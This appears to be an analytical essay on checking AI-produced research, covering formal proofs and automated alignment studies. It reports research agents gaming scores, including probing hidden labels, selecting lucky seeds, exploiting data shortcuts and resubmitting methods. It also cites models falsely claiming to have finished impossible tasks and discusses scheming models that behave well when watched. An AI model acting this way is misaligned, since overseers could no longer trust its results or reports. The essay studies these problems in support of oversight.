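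Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that ten weeks later Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, proved blowup without any force and supplied a Lean version. They numerically built an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. This theorem is stronger than the one with a smooth force, because a force of zero is also smooth. The kernel would certify either theorem in the same way, so comparing them takes someone who knows the subject.

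Practical importance is also a separate question. In a post five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that a solution would not radically change how people model weather or climate, because engineers already know well what their fluid simulations can and cannot do. He thought the problem's value lay mostly in the mathematics people would develop while trying to solve it, and he worried that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

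### OpenAI's October release

In early October 2026, OpenAI published a large batch of mathematics. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Buzzard counts 722 papers, so many of the results presumably had more than one paper. About 45% of the papers included some Lean code.

Roughly 400 papers in OpenAI's release have no machine-checked proof, so a reader has to rely on the written argument. By mid-November, three of them had been withdrawn because of a sign error. That is a low rate, but it reflects only the mistakes people had found in about five weeks, and retractions in other fields have long lagged far behind errors.

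The papers with Lean code also need a closer look. Buzzard says that 290 theorems have code, and that in about 38 cases (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in itself. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that some formalisations were unfinished when the company decided to publish.

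For many of the other papers, nobody had yet worked through all four questions. Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures and pointed out that anyone could run the tests. The first question takes the longest to answer because a person has to compare each formal statement with the paper. Doing this for 290 theorems from many branches of mathematics requires many specialists who can also read Lean.

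The release prompted calls to formalise all of mathematics as soon as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, sympathise with the goal but warn that a hasty effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. Their concern is understandable, because every statement depends on the definitions beneath it. The Riemann proof was quick to certify because experts had already vetted the definitions in Mathlib. If AI systems add definitions faster than people can read them, later theorems will be harder to interpret, even though the kernel still accepts their proofs.

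### Novelty and credit

The best-known false alarm in AI mathematics involved correct proofs that had already been published. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marked a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing solutions by searching the literature. Weil deleted the post.

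Finding those papers was useful, because some were obscure and Bloom could update the list. The announcement was wrong about who had solved the problems. A proof checker would not have caught this error, since Lean would accept a decades-old proof as readily as a new one. To catch it, a screener has to check the evidence that the problem was open, then search for earlier solutions under other names.

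It is harder to decide who deserves credit when a new proof borrows an old idea. According to the newsletter The AI Architect, Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, complained that a sphere-packing proof from OpenAI reuses an argument from his 2016 paper without citing it. Even if Miller is right, the theorem could still be new and the proof valid.

The Navier–Stokes announcement led to a similar argument over credit, which De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe in *After Math*. Just before the announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved blowup with a smooth force for several related equations. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) traces their work to earlier results by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. How much each group contributed depends on which ideas were hard to find and who had them first, which the Lean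 files don't show because they contain only the finished argument.

### Proofs that nobody has digested

A certificate that passes all four of Buzzard's tests removes nearly all doubt about whether the formal theorem is true, though it does not settle what people get from the proof. A referee, a rerun or a replication offers far less certainty. This is why a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could win acceptance within a day, while other famous announcements took weeks or months to collapse.

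Tao ranks three results from 20 November by how well people had "digested" them. A proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, comes first because it has a paper mathematicians can read. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof comes second because its general strategy is clear, but someone still has to write it up properly. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis comes last because it existed only in Lean. All three had Lean versions, so formal verification does not explain the ranking.

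Mathematicians often value a proof for methods they can apply to other problems, and they cannot apply a method they do not understand. Alpöge suspects that most of the 17 million lines in his proof are unnecessary.

AI systems could help to explain the proof, but their explanation would not be machine-checked. As Bastounis and colleagues point out, translating a Lean proof back into prose raises the same problem as translating prose into Lean, because someone has to check that the two mean the same thing. Early attempts at a guide to the Riemann proof show the difficulty. The online map of the code uses software to predict which area of mathematics each file belongs to, and the predictions agree with a language model's reading only about half the time.

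## Testing claimed advances in AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend, including in situations the developers did not foresee. A proof checker can't verify that an AI system is safe, because nobody can yet state that claim formally. Research agents now also work on alignment, and some of the results they announce are scores that anyone with the model can measure again. Claims about how a future system will behave once people depend on it are much harder to test.

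*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sorts research tasks by how well people can judge the results. A crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, has a clear test of success. A fuzzy task has no such test, though people may still judge it well, as when they decide whether a photograph shows a bus. A hard-to-supervise task also has no clear test, and people make systematic errors when they judge it. The paper's main example is estimating the probability that the next AI model is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

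Scores can support only limited claims about safety. A model that passes all 200 questions in a test of deception could still have a true failure rate of 1.5%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. To show with the same confidence that failures happen less than once in a million conversations, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange if the model can tell when someone is testing it.

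### Nine agents and a score of 0.97

People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine research agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion. In the main task, the strong model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

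The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student scores 75% after learning from the teacher, then the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

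Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23 at best. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. Each agent proposed its own ideas, trained models and sent predictions to a scoring server, and the agents shared their findings and code.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would have worked 112. The people were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The researchers also gave each agent a different direction to explore, which led to much faster progress than letting the agents choose.

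The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is somewhat inflated by choosing the best of many attempts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set in effect became a validation set. Luck alone probably can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but a method that exploits a quirk of the data could, so tests on other data are more informative.

### New datasets and a production model

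Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new datasets, one for judging mathematical answers and one for judging code. They allowed themselves to adjust a method's settings but not to add or remove parts of it. They then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's training system.

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | The best one | Recovered 0.97 of the gap |
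| Mathematics and code | The best one | Worked on both |
| Mathematics and code | Another of the agents' methods | Worked on mathematics, failed on code |
| Production training of Claude Sonnet 4 | One that had recovered 0.78 on chat preferences | Gained 0.5 points, within the noise |

The production test used a different method from the one that scored 0.97, so it is only indirect evidence about that result. The method used in production first asks the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and showing the replies in both orders. It then estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, for example when the teacher is unsure of its own label. It combines the strong model's and the teacher's judgments into corrected labels, trains the student on them, and repeats the process with the improved student.

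On the production data, the strong model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, because they only tried a forced choice between A and B and never let the model reason first. The failure on code had a similar cause. That method relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. Both methods needed the strong model to know a lot already, so a screener could have asked in advance whether it did.

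### Shortcuts that survived a change of data

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, they found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. On the code data, they identified which solutions came from the same language model and which models were right more often. They also wrote tests and ran the code. A method that does any of this may score well, but it doesn't use the weak teacher and doesn't help with supervising a stronger system.

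Some agents used small changes in their score to work out hidden labels. In an extreme case of seed selection, an agent trained many copies of a model, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

The usual defence is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ from the training data in some planned way. Wen and colleagues ran such tests for mathematics and code, and some of the shortcuts still passed. The code test used harder problems from the same collection as the training data, but the shortcuts did not depend on difficulty. An agent can still run the code when the problems are harder, and the same models can still tend to be right.

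A better test would change whatever the shortcut relies on, for example by selecting mathematics problems whose most common answer is wrong. Researchers can design such a test only if someone has thought of the shortcut. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, where some patterns that nobody has noticed will no longer hold.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026 a team at Anthropic with some of the same members reported a larger study that closed several of these loopholes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave research agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small open models. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

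Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent surveyed earlier work, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the model. The paper was frozen before there were any results, so the agent could not rewrite its reasoning afterwards. Another copy of Opus 4.8 compared the code with the paper and rejected methods that used benchmark data. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they could not probe the hidden answers one at a time.

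Each problem had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on. For every benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap to a perfect score the agent's method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root, so an agent could not succeed by specialising in one benchmark. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 60%, but a geometric mean of zero.

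On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly appeared in Petri, a tool that uses an AI model to generate scenarios and multi-turn conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which suggests that using several benchmarks was important.

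Some of the held-out benchmarks were harder tests than others. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the agents trained the model against text-based attacks, and the held-out test had it use software tools. For power seeking, the held-out test was a new set of games from a benchmark the agents had already used. Given the earlier study, we would trust the prompt injection result more, because a quirk shared by all the games could also affect the held-out test for power seeking.

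The Petri audits were not fully independent either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and graded the conversations, and another Claude model had designed the training methods, so the two models may share blind spots.

The monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Opus 4.8 did the final review of suspected cheating by copies of itself, so the true rate could be higher. In its summary of the study, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because the model still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning.

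### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it scored. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven.

Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and is therefore biased upwards. They do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

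Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger. For deception, it reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average final result of several runs, each of which selected its best method, while the 20% is the average for six people's proposals. The summary also mentions that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. This could mean a fifth better or 20 percentage points better, so the best person closed somewhere between 62% and 71% of the gap. A fair description is that the agents did somewhat better than the best of six people who had one try each.

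### What happened to the models' other abilities

Training a model to be safer can make it worse at ordinary work. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. Anthropic concludes in its summary that the agents' fixes did not degrade capabilities.

An appendix to another version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that instruction-following fell on all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods still passed because the test used only 200 questions and could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

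All ten scores fell, which is hard to attribute to chance even though no single drop was large enough to rule it out. If the training had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The evidence is weaker than that because the ten projects used only five starting models and the same questions, so their errors are partly shared. We still think the training probably made most of these models worse at following instructions. According to the appendix, the check can rule out a collapse in abilities but cannot certify that they are unchanged.

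The two versions also differ in how much their titles promise. The one with "Well-characterized" in its title describes the human proposals as "one-shot" in its abstract, and its conclusion describes the methods as "largely preserving" general abilities, where the other says "preserving". These added cautions suggest that it is the later version. Chen and colleagues do not appear to have explained the new title, but it fits the evidence better. Every problem they studied already had public benchmarks, which supports "well-characterized". "Reliably" would also require the gains to last, and they did not test whether the gains survive further training on other tasks.

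They also tried the approach on a much larger system. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5's best set of about 2,400 training examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. In this experiment the agent was optimising the score on a Petri audit, so the audit was no longer a held-out test. In its summary, Anthropic calls the result roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production training, but that training has to do much more than fix ten measured problems.

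### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute accept that agents can do well on measurable problems like these. They worry about the next step, in which people combine many such results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

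Part of their argument is that the mistakes left after review would mostly be the kind reviewers are worst at catching. Suppose an agent's papers contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Five obvious and 40 subtle errors remain, so the share of subtle errors rises from half to 89%. This happens to human work too, but developers also train agents on people's approval, which rewards an agent for any error that people fail to notice. Over time, the agent may make more subtle errors.

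They expect other difficulties as well. Agents may make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Agents may also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, or rely on arguments people cannot follow.

There is still little direct evidence that misreporting by AI models is concentrated where people cannot see it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work on hard tasks, but the testers caught these cases, so the figures don't cover misreporting that people miss. The shortcuts in the weak-to-strong study are more relevant because nobody expected them, but the researchers found those too, and nobody knows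 how many they missed.

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could settle the question. In one, an agent would hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. In another, non-experts would review work that experts can grade. The argument would have strong support if most of the errors the non-experts missed were of a few kinds, and if training on their approval made those kinds more common.

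### Ten papers with the same flaw

The argument about combining evidence holds even if every paper is correct. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and agents then write ten papers, each describing a different test. A safe model always passes these tests, and a scheming model passes each one half the time. If the new model passes all ten and the tests are independent, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

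Now suppose that all ten tests rest on the same assumption about how models work, and that there is a 10% chance the assumption is false, in which case a scheming model passes every test. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%, roughly 90 times as high. A thousand more tests of the same kind would leave the probability at about 9%, because they cannot reveal whether the assumption is true.

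Agents may well share more assumptions than people do. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy used the same technique, and 95% of those for power seeking belonged to one family. In the weak-to-strong study, agents that chose their own directions quickly settled on a few. Neither study measured how much a similar number of human teams would converge, but Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers' criticisms of the same papers overlap much more than human reviewers' do.

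One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that undetected severe misalignment across all settings is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. None has a rating stronger than "unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they could fail separately. But the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This could undermine the evidence from both earlier and current models at once.

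### Would people simply discount poor work?

Some researchers reply that people will notice that much AI-generated research is poor, even if they can't tell which parts, and will trust all of it less. Millions of AI-generated papers might then shift people's views only as much as a few thousand human-written papers would. On this view, the main harm is slower progress rather than severe overconfidence.

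The reply is right that readers adjust, but a fixed discount on every paper fails once there are enough papers. In the example, a cautious reader might treat each pass as only 1.1 times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one, when the true ratio for a sound test is 2. After ten papers, this reader estimates the probability of scheming at about 28%, more cautious than the correct 9%. After 100 papers, the same reader's estimate is below 0.01%.

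A reader who instead estimates how likely the papers are to all share a flaw will not become overconfident, however many papers arrive. But in the example that estimate determines almost the whole answer, and making it is the kind of hard-to-supervise judgment Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. We think the reply addresses the worry about a flood of obviously mediocre papers better than the worry about good papers that share an assumption.

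In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the shared flaw. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot depend on this, because a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the flaw.

### Judging the work or the process behind it

In a 2025 essay that Bowkis and colleagues cite, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate research. A reviewer can examine the output, for instance by checking a physics textbook page by page, or examine the process, by asking who wrote the book, how they worked and whether they were trying to get it right.

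Most people who rely on a textbook have checked little of it themselves. They trust the process that produced it, partly because they know roughly how human experts behave. It is harder to trust an AI system in this way, so reviewers have to check more of its output directly. Their checks are least reliable on tasks that are hard to supervise.

People can gather evidence about an agent's process by watching how it behaves on tasks whose answers they can check, and by using tools that examine the model's internal workings. The frozen papers and code checks in the study of ten alignment failures are a simpler form of process evidence. They make it less likely that an agent invented its explanation after seeing the score, but even a perfectly accurate record cannot show that the benchmark measures what people care about.

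Judging an agent's work on uncheckable tasks by its results on checkable ones is also risky. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the agent may learn to predict their flaws. A scheming model could also behave well whenever it expects someone to check. Carlsmith thinks alignment research at the level of top human experts will be easier to evaluate than the work of a superintelligence, and that commercial demand for trustworthy AI science will help. He is less optimistic about conceptual questions that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle.

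### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside evaluators can examine the output and the process if a developer lets them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research.

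*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that estimate for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they found Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

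Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. That argument weakens as models become more capable, so the verdict can't be assumed to hold for the next model. Their review is also an example of the discounting that the reply to Bowkis and colleagues predicts, since they concluded no more than the report supported, despite its length.

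This review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. That version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks before publication.

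METR has since had much better access. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), a Japanese news article, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use its internal systems almost as its own risk team does, and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis. The next month, in its high-access *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

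Readers still cannot check most of that work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps, so readers at least know where they must rely on METR's word.

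People disagree about how far to rely on METR as a check on Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. Its published criticisms are some evidence that these ties do not make it lenient. They do not answer the objection about access, because an evaluator that depends on a company's permission may hesitate to report a seriously damaging finding.

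### Rules for checking safety claims

Outside checks seem rare in alignment research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an external audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample is small and Navaie was the only coder, but even the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification is about 28%.

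Navaie proposes eight principles for such research and a scale from 0 to 2 for scoring how well a paper meets each. Authors would register their hypotheses in advance, publish failures alongside successes and keep an updated list of what remains uncertain. For any major safety claim, they would have to commission at least one hostile replication, in which an independent team tries to make the result fail. If they had to withhold something dangerous or confidential, they would list what they left out, explain why and say how a reviewer could get access.

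The scheme is meant to make claims easier to check, and Navaie says that a high score would not certify a system as safe. Researchers could learn to score well without doing better research, so the proposal includes measures against gaming. Hostile replication seems to us the most valuable of the principles because it is the most likely to expose an assumption that a whole team shares. It would work best if the replicating team used different models and benchmarks.

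A hostile replication of the study of ten alignment failures would cost little, because the code is public and a winning method takes about 30 minutes to train on one graphics processor. An outside team could test all ten on new benchmarks, using another company's model as the auditor and enough questions to determine whether instruction-following really declined. A hostile replication of Anthropic's risk report would require the company's unreleased models and internal records, so only evaluators given access by Anthropic could attempt it.

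## Deciding which claims get expert time

Specialists don't have time to attempt a hostile replication of every claim or spend a week on each one, so somebody has to choose which claims they examine, often after a few minutes with each paper. Mathematicians had rules of thumb for making this choice long before research agents existed.

### Aaronson's signs of a wrong proof

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008) offers ways to decide within ten minutes whether a supposed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Several of the signs concern presentation, such as not using TeX (the standard typesetting system for mathematics), spending pages on textbook definitions, ignoring earlier work, or dwelling on philosophical implications. Aaronson thought the TeX test alone caught at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. A language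 model can now fix all of these faults on request, so a tidy paper no longer counts in a claim's favour.

Another sign of overclaiming is a confident abstract followed by hedges such as "seems to work" near the end of the paper. A model can delete these too, which leaves the reader worse off because the hedges were accurate.

The mathematical signs have held up better. One is an argument that would also prove something known to be false. Aaronson's example is a proof that the logic puzzle 3SAT takes exponential time, when the same argument would apply to 2SAT, a simpler version that computers solve quickly. He wrote the post after people asked him about a fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Three readers had said the paper looked good, but it contained a bug, and someone later argued that the approach, if sound, would have implied P = NP, which most computer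 scientists believe is false. Better prose does not hide this kind of fault, and an AI reviewer can look for it by applying the argument to a case where the conclusion is known to be wrong. Conflict with a known impossibility result is a similar sign. Aaronson added another in the comments, which is failure to discuss the obstacles that stopped earlier attempts.

Two other warning signs may now mislead. Aaronson distrusted papers that jump into technicalities without a new idea, and papers whose techniques seem too weak for the problem. He reasoned that if standard manipulations were enough, somebody would already have found the solution. But that depends on how many manipulations people have tried, and an agent can try far more. Alpöge's 17-million-line Lean proof, which came with only a four-page note, would have looked suspect by the first sign.

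Even in 2008, readers disagreed about how to apply Aaronson's ten signs. One commenter thought that a celebrated and correct paper on a fast test for prime numbers failed three of them, though Aaronson had seen a big new idea in it. He also warned that a paper can fail several signs and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong. He dismissed computer-checkable proofs as no help to a reader facing an ordinary manuscript, but by 2026 a reader could reasonably ask for such a proof.

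### Does good writing still indicate good research?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They used word frequencies in the abstracts to estimate which papers had help from a language model. They then compared the complexity of the writing, based on word and sentence length, with whether a journal or conference had published the work.

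More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance among papers that had them. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 ICLR 2024 submissions, and it also held for promotional language.

The evidence is correlational, and the detector misses authors who heavily edit the model's text. Publication is also a rough measure of quality, particularly for preprints that were barely a year old when the data ended. But even without knowing the cause, a screener can stop treating dense, fluent prose as a good sign.

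Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, found that clear exposition still carries some information in finance. They had GPT-4o referee papers from two 2024 finance meetings, then waited two years to see which ones the top three journals published. A paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to be published there, controlling for author reputation. The model's judgments of correctness and exposition predicted publication, but its judgments of originality and significance did not, and the same was true of GPT-5's judgments.

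The two findings are compatible, because an argument can be clear without long words. Both support using a model to check whether a paper is correct, but not whether it matters. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on the prose will judge papers by famous names and institutions instead. Those would be a poor substitute, at least in psychology, where the original team's experience made little difference to whether a finding replicated.

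### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Researchers can also bet on whether a finding will replicate. In a prediction market, a contract pays one token if the finding replicates and nothing otherwise, so its price serves as a forecast. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects covering 103 findings. If a price of 0.50 or more counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time, compared with 66% for a survey of the same people. Always predicting failure would have been right 51% of the time. Market prices were also too high on average, at 0.63 when only 49% of the findings replicated.

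The SCORE programme got similar results. Its two methods of collecting human forecasts were 76% and 78% accurate, according to the Center for Open Science. A simpler method may do as well. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, a rule based only on the statistical strength of the original result was right 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the final market price. An agent can defeat that rule by reporting the strongest of many attempts, so a screener who uses it also needs to know how many attempts the agent made.

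Automated forecasts have been less reliable. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that SCORE's three machine systems could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. In 2025 the Center for Open Science started a public competition to produce better forecasts. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. None of the ten teams in the first round beat 0.25, but all fifteen in the second did. Before the last round, the Center said the organisers thought models would have to score below 0.20 consistently to be of practical use.

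In that round, which covered 41 claims about health behaviour, only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. The Center for Open Science reports that 46% of the claims replicated overall, compared with 61% in the top fifth of the forecasts and 29% in the bottom fifth. Being in the top fifth therefore multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, whereas passing the example check (90% sensitivity, 5% false positives) multiplies them by 18.

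Markets can do somewhat better than this. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate, then replicated the 12 with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. Ten of the top 12 replicated, as did four of the bottom 12. A screener that passed the top 12 and rejected the bottom 12 would have had a sensitivity of 71% and a false positive rate of 20%. These rates overstate the market's accuracy because they leave out the experiments priced in between.

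A pass from such a screen would raise the probability to 78% if the base rate were 50%, but only to about 3.5% if the base rate were 1%. Forecasts are therefore more useful for ordering a queue of ordinary papers than for recognising a rare breakthrough.

### Invented references in 2.5 million papers

Checking whether the works a paper cites exist takes much less work. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit of biomedical papers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes the method. Software examined 2,471,758 open-access papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. It compared 97.1 million of their references with four databases and counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them. A wrong identifier attached to a real publication counted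 as an ordinary error.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) also reports this rise. The rate was 57% higher among review articles than among other papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works.

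These figures are probably too low. The software skipped about 28 million references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented paper has no identifier of its own. The team also measured how often its flags were right but did not measure how many invented references it missed. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, when papers written with chatbots would have started to reach print, but the audit could not establish the cause.

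In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese news interview by 林 (2026), Topaz said the worst technical difficulty was false alarms, because even a tiny error rate produces many of them across so many references. Human checks put the system's accuracy at 91%. If that means 91% of flagged references were really invented, about 360 flags were wrong. That would be roughly four for every million references checked, a lower rate of false accusations than most other checks have.

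Reviewers can learn very little from a clean reference list, since nearly all papers have one. An invented reference shows that the authors did not check their citations properly, but the result may still be sound. Topaz began the project after an editor queried a nonexistent reference in a commentary he had polished with a chatbot. He had checked the whole list and missed it. When a paper has a single invented reference, the sensible response is to return it and look harder at the rest. A paper with 18 fake references out of 30, like one the audit found, deserves less patience.

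### Which check should come first

If a claim has to pass every check, and the checks reject claims independently, the cheapest order starts with the lowest cost per rejection:

cost per rejection = cost of the check / share of claims it rejects

Suppose an AI review costs $1 and rejects half of all claims, while a rerun costs $500 and rejects 80%. That is $2 per rejection for the review and $625 for the rerun. If the second check is run only on claims that pass the first, running the review first costs an average of $251 per claim, and running the rerun first costs just over $500. A reference check that costs five cents but rejects one paper in 277 costs about $14 per rejection, so when checks are ordered by cost per rejection, it comes after the AI review even though it is cheaper to run.

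The rule counts every rejection as a gain, so it favours harsh checks over accurate ones. Until someone has measured how many true claims a cheap check rejects, a failure should lower the claim's place in the queue or send it back to the authors. The order also has to reflect which errors each check can expose:

| Check | Cost | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| References exist | Very low | Nobody checked the citations properly | Whether the result is true |
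| AI review of the text | Low | A specific flaw, if someone confirms it | Whether the paper matches the work |
| Tracing numbers to logs | Low, if the logs exist | A missing or contradictory record | Lucky runs and unfair comparisons |
| Rerun of the original code | Moderate to high | The code does not produce the number, or the rerun went wrong | Leaked data, lucky seeds, bad reasoning |
| New seeds or held-out data | High | The result may have depended on luck or leakage | Whether the conclusion follows |
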